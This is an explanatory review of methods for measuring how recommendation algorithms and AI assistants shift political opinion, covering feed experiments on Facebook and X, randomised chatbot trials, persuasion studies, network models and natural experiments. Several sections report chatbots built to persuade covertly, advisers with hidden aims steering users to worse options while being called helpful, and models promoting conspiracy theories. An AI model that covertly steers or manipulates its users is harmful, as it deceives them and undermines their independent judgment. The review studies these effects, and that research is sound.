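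In 2024, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the control group's feed had changed partway through the study. Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after election day.

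For every 100 untrustworthy items in the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed would have contained 59. Undoing a 24% cut would raise that to roughly 78 (59 ÷ 0.76), so the ordinary algorithm would have reduced such content by about 22% rather than 41%. The correction is uncertain because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the emergency changes covered only part of the experiment.

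Guess and colleagues accepted in their reply that the control condition had changed and that this might limit how far their results apply elsewhere, but said that it did not make the study invalid (Beckwith, 2024, *Science publishes eLetter on 2023 study by Guess et al*). Random assignment still gives a fair comparison between the two feeds that people had, but that comparison is a poor guide to Facebook's ranking in an ordinary month, which is what many readers wanted to know about. An editorial in *Science* went further and said that the emergency measures may have swayed the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

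Bagchi and colleagues also warn that a company could improve its ranking algorithm while it knows researchers are watching. An investigator can guard against this by collecting feeds from the control group throughout an experiment, and from some people who aren't taking part.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment without X's cooperation by paying people to change a setting. They assigned 4,965 active US users at random to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023. Before the study, 1,206 had used the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off.

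| Outcome (positive means more conservative, except for the last two rows) | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| All views on policy and current news | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 SD | +0.04 SD |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 SD | 0.00 SD |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 SD | +0.01 SD |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 SD | 0.00 SD |
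| Use of X | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD |

Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right, but switching it off did not move them back. In the raw data, 40.9% of those who switched it on held a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33.4% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching it off had no statistically significant effects. The switching-off group was three times as large as the switching-on group, so a lack of participants does not explain this. The reported P value for all views combined implies a margin of error of about 0.04 SD, which excludes a full reversal of 0.12 SD.

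The most likely explanation is that people kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm. After the experiment, 11.7% of those who had switched it on followed at least one conservative account in the researchers' data, compared with 8.0% of those who had not. The share of posts from conservative accounts in people's chronological feeds was also 9 percentage points higher among those who had switched the algorithm on. Turning it off at that point would not have removed those posts.

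The two groups also differed before the study began. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated, and they used X more for news. The contrast remained after adjusting for such differences, but unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, might still explain it. A stronger test would switch the algorithm on for some chronological users and later switch it off for half of them.

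This result means that experiments that only remove exposure can miss an effect that has already happened. Suppose a feed raises its users' support for road pricing from 46% to 50% in their first month, mainly by leading them to follow campaigners. A year later, a researcher gives half of them a chronological feed. If both halves stay at 50%, the experiment finds no effect, although the feed caused the whole rise. The 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiments could have missed an effect of this kind, but their results are also what one would expect if the algorithms had never had an effect. To distinguish between these two possibilities, researchers need to study people who have not yet been exposed, such as new users or people in a country where the platform has not yet introduced the feature.

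The X experiment also shows the risk of inferring an algorithm's effect by combining separate studies. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching the algorithm on did not increase hostility between parties. Two other studies together suggest that it would, since Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's algorithm favoured hostile tweets, and Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile posts made people colder towards their opponents. The extension used by Piccardi and colleagues may have changed feeds more sharply than X's own ranking does, and the studies covered different periods.

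### Separating users' choices from the ranking

A feed can favour one side because of whom its users follow, what its ranking system is set to promote, or a deliberate choice by the company. To find the cause, investigators can compare the real feed with a chronological one, change the ranking target, and inspect the code and weights.

Suppose half of all road-pricing posts on a network are favourable. For one group of users, favourable posts make up 55% of the road-pricing posts in their chronological feeds, 62% in a feed ranked only by predicted engagement, and 66% in their actual feeds. Users' choices account for 5 points of the increase and the engagement target for 7. The remaining 4 could come from deliberate weighting, a fault or an undisclosed part of the ranking, which this comparison cannot distinguish.

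A chronological feed is an imperfect measure of users' choices. The X experiment showed that the algorithm influences whom people follow, so the algorithm may have caused some of those 5 points. A chronological feed isn't neutral either. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* notes that in the study by Guess and colleagues, Facebook's ranking showed people less political content from like-minded sources than a chronological feed did.

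An algorithmic feed may also draw on a wider set of posts. X's For You feed includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so comparing it with the Following feed measures the combined effect of adding and reordering posts. The added posts may matter a great deal. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) cites an audit of X with 120 scripted accounts during the 2024 election, in which right-leaning accounts gained the most from being shown to people who did not follow them. Comparing only posts from followed accounts in both feeds would isolate the effect of reordering.

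The ranking target can favour one side of a debate even if it includes no measure of political opinion. Many platforms predict how likely a user is to react to a post in each of several ways, multiply each probability by a weight, and add the results. Suppose a calm post about road pricing has a 3% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply, while an angry one has a 2% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. If likes have a weight of 1 and replies a weight of 10, the calm post scores 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.08 and the angry one scores 0.02 + 0.30 = 0.32. If replies have a weight of 0, the calm post ranks higher, with 0.03 against 0.02. When opponents of a policy are angrier than its supporters, a high weight on replies therefore tilts the feed towards the opponents.

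Auditors can test whether a ranking system's target causes a bias by re-ranking the same posts for a different target. Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets they had collected by how much each participant said they wanted to see them. The new timeline contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's, so ranking for engagement probably caused part of the excess. But the new timeline may also have shown people more tweets they agreed with, so changing the target could replace one bias with another.

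However, maximising engagement may not explain everything a platform does. The alternative rankings that Stray and colleagues tested reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Reddit but increased it on X, by 0.32 minutes a day. If X's ranking had been maximising time on the site, replacing it should have reduced that time. X may have been optimising for something else, or doing a poor job of maximising time on the site.

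Deliberate weighting is the hardest cause to establish from outside. Morosini and colleagues found that X showed 22% more right-leaning posts to left-leaning personas and 24% more to right-leaning ones. Personalisation is a poor explanation, because it should have moved the two groups' feeds in opposite directions. The company could have favoured conservatives, but a neutral ranking target would produce the same pattern if conservative posts attract more reactions from everyone. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content well before Elon Musk bought the company, which is evidence against blaming him alone.

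Published code can prove that a system favors an account or topic if it contains a rule that boosts it by name. The absence of such a rule is much weaker evidence that the system is neutral, because a preference can also be stored in the model's weights, which reading the code won't reveal. X has released the code of its recommendation system, but Morosini and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot verify it without the model's weights and the data it runs on. With access to the complete system, an investigator could rank the same posts for the same users with and without a suspected adjustment and measure how much the balance changes.

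## Measuring the effect on people who use the system

Suppose 54% of an assistant's users support road pricing, compared with 46% of people who don't use it. This gap could exist even if the assistant had never changed anyone's mind. For example, 60% of city dwellers and 40% of other people might support the policy, and city dwellers might make up 70% of users but 30% of non-users. Support would then be 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54% among users and 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 40% = 46% among non-users.

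In symbols, let *Y*₁ be a person's opinion if they use the assistant and *Y*₀ their opinion if they don't. Comparing users with non-users gives

E[*Y*₁ | users] − E[*Y*₀ | non-users] = E[*Y*₁ − *Y*₀ | users] + (E[*Y*₀ | users] − E[*Y*₀ | non-users]).

The investigator wants to estimate E[*Y*₁ − *Y*₀ | users], the effect on the people who use the assistant. The term E[*Y*₀ | users] − E[*Y*₀ | non-users] is the gap between the two groups that would exist even if nobody used it. In this example, that gap accounts for all eight points.

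Investigators can adjust for where people live, but users may also differ in ways that no survey recorded, such as how much they trust economists. Following the same people over time removes differences that stay constant. It doesn't remove the bias that arises if a trial scheme opens in the cities and wins over residents, because support will then rise faster among users regardless of the assistant's answers. Causation can also run backwards, since people who are warming to road pricing may be more likely to ask about it. Assigning people at random avoids all these problems, because the groups would then hold the same opinions on average if nobody used the assistant.

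### What to randomise

In the simplest experiment, researchers ask a random half of a group of users to give up the assistant for some weeks, then compare the two halves' opinions. This measures the total effect of having the assistant, but people may replace it with a rival. If the rival leans the same way, the experiment will find no effect even though both assistants are moving opinion. Researchers therefore need to record what people used instead.

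Shorter experiments usually give the control group another task, and the choice of task determines what the comparison measures. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), 616 people gave their views on whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Some then discussed it aloud with GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue for one side, argue for the other, or take no particular stance. The control group recorded their views without talking to a model. Comparing the control group with the people whose model was told to take no particular stance shows what talking to the model adds to just thinking about the subject. The other two versions show how far the same model can move people when instructed to argue for a side.

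Researchers can also give everyone an assistant and randomise which version each person gets. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for it or against it. The model could substantially raise or lower belief, depending on its instructions. It was much less able to promote the theory when told to give only accurate information. An investigator could measure the effect of a model's own lean on road pricing by comparing users of the normal assistant with users of a version adjusted until an audit finds no lean on that topic.

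Comparing different companies' models is less informative. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) randomly assigned people to chatbots from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. This design can show that one model persuades more than another, but it cannot detect an effect on opinion that all four share.

When researchers can't control who uses a system, they can randomly encourage some people to use it. Suppose they offer half of a sample a free subscription, which raises use from 30% to 50%, and support for road pricing ends up 0.4 points higher in that half. The offer led an extra 20% of people to use the system, so the estimated effect on them is 0.4 ÷ 0.20 = 2 points. This works only if the offer affects opinion solely through use and doesn't put anyone off using the system. Because only a fifth of people respond to the offer, the average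 effect is a fifth as large, and the experiment needs 25 times as many participants as one that controls use directly.

### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) is the most direct test of everyday steering so far. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a custom chatbot that argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

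Stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single overt conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

By a rough calculation, the smaller estimate is likely precise enough to rule out an effect close to 0.36 SD, but not an effect of zero. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,053 people. If people's opinions at the start also explained 75% of the variation in their opinions at the end, the margin of error would be about 0.043 SD, and the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.01 to 0.08. Even if the starting opinions explained nothing, the upper limit would be only 0.12.

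The 0.034 effect is an average over everyone who had the stealth chatbot, including anyone who never raised the topic. If the chatbot affected only people who raised it, the average effect on them was 0.034 divided by their share of the group.

| Share of users who raised the topic | Implied effect on those users |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.034 SD |
| 50% | 0.07 SD |
| 10% | 0.34 SD |

In the top row, passing remarks hardly persuade anyone. In the bottom row, they persuade almost as well as an overt conversation, and the total effect is small only because the topic rarely comes up. In that case, a referendum that led everyone to ask about the policy would make the same chatbot about ten times as influential. An investigator running an experiment like this should therefore use the conversation logs to count how many people discussed the topic, and how often.

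The experiment measured only the effect of deliberate persuasion, because any lean in the unmodified chatbot reached both groups and cancelled out of the comparison. But a chatbot told to argue at every opportunity should usually influence people more than one that describes a policy a little too favourably, so a mild lean on one policy would probably move people by less than the experiment's 0.034 SD over the same period. In the road-pricing case, a one-point change among users would explain at most a quarter of the four-point national rise, even if everyone in the country used the assistant.

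### How many people an experiment needs

To detect a difference of *d* SD between two groups as reliably as in the audit calculation, each group needs about

*n* = 2 × (2.8 ÷ *d*)² × (1 − *R*²)

people. Here *R*² is the share of the variation in final opinions that baseline opinions explain. Most differences between people existed before the experiment began, and removing them makes a small effect easier to see.

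| Effect | Example of an effect this large | People per group with no baseline | People per group if *R*² is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 SD | One overt conversation (Kalla) | 120 | 30 |
| 0.12 SD | Switching on X's algorithm (Gauthier and colleagues) | 1,100 | 270 |
| 0.034 SD | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion (Kalla) | 13,600 | 3,400 |

With 1,053 people per group and an *R*² of 0.75, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.061 SD, but only about a one-in-three chance of detecting one of 0.034 SD. Finding no effect in a study of that size is good evidence against an effect of 0.1 SD, but weak evidence against one of 0.03 SD.

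Long experiments also lose participants. In one experiment in Chen, Kalla and colleagues' *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), 5,198 people took part at the start and 3,412 completed a survey five weeks later. At that rate, a study that needs 3,400 people per group at the end must recruit about 5,200 per group. Dropout can also bias the result. If opponents of road pricing get irritated with an assistant that favours it and leave the study, average support among those who remain will be higher, even if the assistant persuaded no one.

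These numbers are why so few researchers have tested repeated exposure. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) concluded that an experiment would need an unrealistic number of respondents to detect the accumulated effect of several exposures to partisan media.

### What to measure and what to tell participants

Researchers should measure people's opinions before and after they use the system, since people may not notice that it has steered them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about purchases and personal problems. Some advisers had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option. These advisers raised the odds that people would prefer such an option by roughly five to eight times, yet at least three-quarters of participants called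 them helpful.

Averaging the answers to several questions also gives a more reliable measure than using one question. Chen and colleagues, for example, combined answers to three questions about policy towards undocumented immigrants.

People may change their opinions without changing their behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both and found no correlation between the effects on attitudes and the effects on actions such as signing petitions. An experiment showing that an assistant made people more favourable to road pricing is therefore weak evidence that they will vote for it.

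Participants should not know which version they have, because knowing can change the result. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), disclosing that a chatbot was meant to persuade made it less persuasive. If a consent form fully described a chatbot designed to persuade covertly, the study would probably underestimate its effect. Researchers usually ask participants to consent to a general description and explain the details afterwards, but an ethics committee must accept some concealment.

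### How persuasive a chatbot can be

Most experiments measure what a model can do when it has someone's full attention. The strongest results come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with a model about something other than politics.

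The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The researchers let the debaters choose the topics, paid them to prepare, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The models shifted opinion by about 13 points, more than any group of people did.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points (95% interval) | The models' lead, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
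| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they supply. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models lost their lead over the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

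This may help explain why the stealth chatbot had so little effect. A remark about an economic policy, slipped into an answer about something else, can include far fewer facts than a long reply to a direct question about road pricing.

The effect of a persuasive conversation partly wears off. According to *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Chen and colleagues found that 57% remained after five weeks. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants after five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), or about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

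The gap between overt and stealth persuasion therefore depends on when researchers measure it. If the effect of Kalla's overt conversation faded to 15% of its initial size, it would be about 0.05 SD after several months, not far from the 0.034 SD that stealth persuasion produced. An assistant that people keep using can also renew its effect, unlike a single conversation.

### From the laboratory to daily use

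Several writers have objected that experiments like these provide little evidence about influence outside the laboratory. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. Chen and colleagues make a similar distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. In experiments, researchers pay participants to read the message, which guarantees that they receive it.

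In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) accepts that models beat experts in narrow tasks but considers the tasks contrived. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested charitable giving, where a model raised donations by about 21p per person and professional canvassers raised them by 7p. Linch points out that people were giving away only part of a £1 bonus, which may not predict larger donations. Linch's best guess is that current AIs' skill at persuasion, broadly defined, is between that of a typical person and a typical professional. Linch bases this estimate more on the apparent lack of effects in the world than on the experiments.

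*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) also finds no evidence of such persuasion in real-world use. But the lack of visible effects is much better evidence about campaigns than about assistants, whose conversations leave no public trace.

Attention is also less of an obstacle for an assistant than for a campaign, because an assistant's users start conversations themselves, while a campaign has to persuade strangers to start one. Users may still pay little attention to the particular topic. Kalla's experiment tested people who were already using the chatbot and still found little effect, which is better evidence for the sceptics' conclusion than the absence of famous cases. Kalla also concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots cannot force people into openly persuasive conversations.

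An investigator needs both kinds of experiment. A laboratory experiment measures how much an assistant could shift the opinions of people who ask it about road pricing, while an experiment in daily use measures how much it shifts its users' opinions given how often they ask about it.

### How far one policy and eight weeks generalise

Kalla tested a single economic policy that participants already had a view on. Opinions on less familiar matters may be easier to change. In the study by Sabour and colleagues, advisers shifted choices by up to 38 percentage points although, as in Kalla's study, they hid their aims. But their users had come for advice and were choosing between options such as fitness trackers. The closest political equivalent may be a voter who asks an assistant about candidates for a minor local office, and Kalla's result is weak evidence about that case.

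The stealth chatbot also argued against each person's existing view, whereas a model that leans towards road pricing pushes everyone towards it. The model's effect on opponents might resemble the effect Kalla measured, but supporters already favour road pricing, so their views can't shift as far in that direction.

Eight weeks may also be too short for the full effect to build up. Suppose the chatbot gives the same push every week and a share *r* of the accumulated effect survives from one week to the next. The effect then levels off at 0.034 ÷ (1 − *r*⁸) SD. The fading that Chen and colleagues observed implies an *r* of about 0.89, which gives a limit of 0.06 SD. If the effect fell to 15% of its initial size over ten months, as it did in the longer follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, *r* would be about 0.96 and the limit about 0.11 SD. Both limits are larger than the eight-week result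 but far below the effect of one overt conversation. They could be too low if people come to trust an assistant more over the years, or too high if they learn to ignore its opinions.

### Comparing the influence with informed deliberation

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging whether a change of opinion was for the better by comparing it with the results of deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. People who disagree about a policy may still be able to agree that this is a fair way to change minds.

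Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and chatbot behaviour from four earlier US polls. They randomly assigned each of 4,088 people to a topic and one of six models. Three-quarters discussed the topic with the model, which had no instructions to persuade them, and the rest talked to it about travel.

The proposals that gained support after people talked with the models tended to be those that had gained support in the deliberative polls. This relationship was statistically significant both for US policy and for questions about chatbots. It did not appear among people who had talked with the models about travel, so using a chatbot does not by itself explain it.

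The models did not reproduce every effect of deliberation. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the original polls, but hardly changed (+0.03) after conversations with the models. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might be the reason, since a chatbot may challenge people less than a fellow citizen with opposing views would, but they did not test this.

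The six models also had similar effects on opinion, with no significant overall differences, so only the comparison with the travel group revealed their influence.

A high correlation across proposals can also hide a political lean. Suppose that deliberation raises support for three left-wing proposals by 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 points, and a model raises it by 0.7, 1.1 and 1.5. The two sets of changes correlate perfectly, but the model raises support for each proposal by half a point more than deliberation does. An investigator should therefore compare the size of the changes as well as their correlation.

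For road pricing, this would require a recent deliberative poll on the policy. Hewitt and colleagues left out issues such as immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. If deliberation raised support from 46% to 52%, and talking to the assistant raised it from 46% to 50%, the assistant would at least have moved opinion in the same direction as informed debate. If deliberation instead lowered support, the investigator should read the conversations to see which claims moved people and whether they were true, because the assistant might have supplied accurate information that the poll's organisers left out. Hewitt and colleagues consider a mismatch more worrying when the assistant's influence would benefit the company that made it.

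## Measuring the effect on a whole population

Suppose an experiment shows that an assistant raises support for road pricing by 2 percentage points among its users, who make up a quarter of the population. National support would then rise by half a point if users influenced nobody else and nobody reacted to the change. The rise would be larger if users repeated what they learned to friends who don't use the assistant, and smaller if drivers' groups noticed the shift and campaigned harder against the policy. An investigator therefore has to measure the effect on the population directly or model how opinions spread.

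### How a network can amplify a lean

The network model that Tsirtsis and colleagues use for AI-edited posts extends the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which sociologists use to describe how people's opinions influence one another. In its full form, person *i* updates their opinion in each round by the rule

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *λ*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(0) + (1 − *λ*ᵢ) Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ *f*(*x*ⱼ(*t*)).

- *x*ᵢ(0) is the person's starting opinion, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and *x*ᵢ(*t*) is their opinion after *t* rounds.
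- *λ*ᵢ is their stubbornness, the weight they keep on their starting opinion.
- *W*ᵢⱼ is the share of their attention that goes to person *j*. Each person's shares add up to 1.
- *f*(*x*) = *mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν* is the position a post expresses after editing. As before, *m* is the weight on the original post and *ν* is the AI's neutral point.

The effect on average opinion has a simple formula if everyone is equally stubborn and everyone's posts receive the same total attention. Averaging the rule over all *N* people then gives

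*x̄*(*t* + 1) = *λx̄*(0) + (1 − *λ*)[*mx̄*(*t*) + (1 − *m*)*ν*].

Opinion settles when a further round changes nothing. Setting *x̄*(*t* + 1) and *x̄*(*t*) to the same value *x̄*, solving for it and subtracting the starting average gives

*x̄* − *x̄*(0) = [(1 − *λ*) ÷ (1 − *m*(1 − *λ*))] × (1 − *m*)(*ν* − *x̄*(0)).

The term (1 − *m*)(*ν* − *x̄*(0)) is the one-off lean, the average change that editing makes to posts before anyone has influenced anyone else. The fraction in square brackets is the amplification factor.

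If stubbornness is 0.2, *m* is 0.9, the neutral point is 0.7 and average opinion is 0.5, the one-off lean is (1 − 0.9) × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.02. The factor is 0.8 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 2.86, so average opinion shifts by about 0.057. In the first round, readers absorb 80% of the lean, or 0.016. They then write from their new position, and each later round adds 72% (0.8 × 0.9) as much as the round before, for a total of 0.016 ÷ (1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.057.

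Opinion can shift less even when the factor is larger. In this example, raising *m* from 0.5 to 0.99 increases the factor from 1.3 to 3.8 but reduces the shift from 0.13 to 0.008. With *m* at 0.9, the network amplifies the lean only if stubbornness is below about 0.47.

In simulations, Tsirtsis and colleagues found shifts of up to 8.9 times the one-off lean. They used a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users and edits that Gemma 3 12B made to posts about abortion. They assumed that 60% of users had the model edit every post, that nobody rejected an edit, and that no outside news or events reached users. The size of the effect depended on how stubborn the simulated users were and how evenly opinion was divided at the start.

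In the simple formula, the factor can't exceed (1 − *λ*) ÷ *λ*, so reaching 8.9 requires a stubbornness of about 0.1 or less, which means people would have to give the posts they read at least nine times as much weight as their own starting opinion. Kalla found that eight weeks of stealth persuasion hardly moved anyone, which suggests that most people are more stubborn than that about policies they already have a view on, although friends may be more persuasive than a chatbot. So 8.9 is better treated as an upper extreme than as a forecast.

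Simulating the public with LLMs instead of equations creates another problem, because the LLMs have leanings of their own. A simulated public might come to favour road pricing, for example, simply because the LLM playing it does. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) fitted equation-based models to discussions among LLMs. Adding a constant pull towards the LLM's own position on the topic cut the error in predicted average opinion by up to 88%. In *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, Nasim and Fay (2026) compared simulated campaigns with matching runs that had no campaign. On some topics, opinion drifted enough without a campaign to account for a sizeable part of the campaign's apparent effect.

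### When the control group is affected too

Spillover can make an ordinary randomised experiment miss an effect. Suppose a platform gives the editing tool from the worked example to a random half of its users and later compares the two halves. In the network model, the tool changes what a person's readers see, not what that person reads. Both halves read the same mixture of edited and unedited posts, so the tool moves both from 0.50 to about 0.53 and the comparison shows no difference.

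If an assistant persuades its own users, an experiment will show a difference between users and non-users, but that difference may understate the effect on the whole population. Suppose that using the assistant raises a person's support for road pricing by 2 points, and that living in a community where half the people use it raises everyone's support by another point. Users end up 3 points higher and non-users 1 point higher, so the measured effect is 2 points. If everyone used the assistant and the community effect doubled, support would rise by 4 points.

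Researchers can measure the effect on a whole population by randomising whole communities, such as towns or groups of users who mostly follow one another. They can give the assistant to everyone in some towns, half the people in others, and nobody in the rest. Comparing towns where everyone has it with towns where nobody does gives the total effect. Comparing people without the assistant in the towns where half have it with people in the towns where nobody does gives the spillover. This works only if few people in one town influence people in another, which is more plausible for local conversation than for a national social network.

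Randomising towns also makes the estimate much less precise, because people in the same town tend to have similar opinions. Suppose researchers survey 500 people in each of 40 towns, and differences between towns account for 2% of the variation in opinion. The 20,000 respondents are then equivalent to 20,000 ÷ (1 + 499 × 0.02) ≈ 1,800 independent ones. That is enough to detect an effect of about 0.13 SD, nearly four times the size of the stealth effect. Surveying more people in the same towns would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2,000 independent respondents. Adding towns would help more, as would measuring opinion in each town beforehand and subtracting it.

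### Natural experiments with chatbots

Few companies will assign assistants to towns at random, so researchers look for events with a similar effect, such as an update released in one country but not another. They usually analyse these events with difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in the affected one. Suppose support for road pricing rises from 46% to 50% in a country where an update made the assistant more favourable to it, and from 44% to 47% in a neighbouring country that did not get the update. The estimated effect is (50 − 46) − (47 − 44) = 1 percentage point. This assumes that support would have risen equally in both countries without the update. Similar trends beforehand make the assumption more believable but cannot prove it.

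When no single country is a good match, researchers can build a synthetic control, a weighted average of several unaffected places, chosen so that the average followed the same path as the affected place before the event. They can then repeat the analysis on each unaffected place as if the event had happened there. If the affected place has the largest gap from its synthetic control among 20 places, chance alone would produce that ranking about 5% of the time.

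**Outages.** In a study of eight ChatGPT outages in 2023, Singapore Management University researchers found that stock trading fell by roughly 10% of its average volume. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) uses 21 outages and compares each with the same times of day on the previous five trading days. Both designs assume that nothing else affected trading during the outages, and the Singapore researchers checked the news for failures of other services. The assumption would fail if big news caused both a rush to ChatGPT and the outage. Outages are useful for studying trading because it responds within minutes. But if eight weeks of steering moves opinion by 0.034 SD at a steady rate, losing the assistant for four hours would change opinion by about 0.0001 SD, which no survey could detect.

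**Bans.** Italy blocked ChatGPT from 31 March to 28 April 2023. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues) argues that the ban is a good natural experiment for economic questions because the regulator acted on privacy grounds. The comparison also requires people in Italy to have lost access. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found a sizeable but short-lived fall in output, and argues that it was short-lived because Italians found ways around the block. *Beyond Code* (2025), a study of software developers, explains how such workarounds dilute the estimated effect. If a quarter of users keep their access, a true effect of 4 points will look like 3.

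None of these three studies measured political opinion. The most similar study with a political outcome is *Censorship in Democracy* (2024), about the European Union's 2022 ban on the Russian outlets RT and Sputnik. It compares the slant of tweets by people in five EU countries who had interacted with the outlets to that of tweets by similar people in Britain and Switzerland, which the ban did not cover. The design assumes that the invasion of Ukraine, which happened at almost the same time, affected both groups' tweets equally.

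**Staggered launches.** *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compares petitions in the United States, Britain and Canada with those in Australia. Trends had been similar before the platform introduced its AI writing tool. The tool changed how people wrote petitions but not how they fared, so a change in text is weak evidence that the effect on readers has changed.

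A launch that reaches everyone at once leaves no obvious control group. When ChatGPT's search function became available to all its users, *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) compared 945 households that had used ChatGPT without an account with 429 that had used only its rival Gemini. ChatGPT use rose, with no detectable fall in ordinary web searches. The comparison assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without the launch. Using it to measure shifts in opinion would also require that Gemini not share ChatGPT's lean, because the comparison would miss any shift that both systems caused.

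**Version changes.** *Large Language Lovers* (2026) examines a Reddit community of people with AI companions before and after the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. It uses an interrupted time series, which tests for a sudden jump or a change of slope at that date. Without a control group, the result depends on the assumption that the earlier trend would otherwise have continued. Members of a community devoted to AI may also have been reacting to news of the release rather than to anything the new model told them.

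A version change is probably the best opportunity in the road-pricing case. If audits show that an update made one assistant 10 points more favourable and left its rivals unchanged, the investigator can compare later opinion among the users of each. People will keep using the assistant, so the comparison won't include the effects of losing a useful tool. Withdrawing an editing feature could test the network model in a similar way. Tsirtsis and colleagues note that LinkedIn has dropped its tool for improving posts after more than two years. The test would fail if users moved to another editor with the same lean.

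In all these designs, a longer study gives a slow shift in opinion more time to appear, but also makes it harder to separate the AI system's effect from other changes. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) ends its main analysis six months after ChatGPT's launch, before many people were using it. Many more were using it by 2024 and 2025, but Google had also begun to show AI summaries and to display Reddit threads more prominently, so the study does not attribute later changes to ChatGPT.

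### Tracing a change in vocabulary

Researchers have traced one change in a whole population, in word choice, to language models. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, counted words in 15.1 million biomedical abstracts. They extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict how often it should appear in 2024. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as predicted. During the COVID pandemic, the excess words had been about subject matter, such as "respiratory", but in 2024 almost all were stylistic. From groups of such words, the researchers estimated that LLMs had processed at least 13.5% of the year's abstracts.

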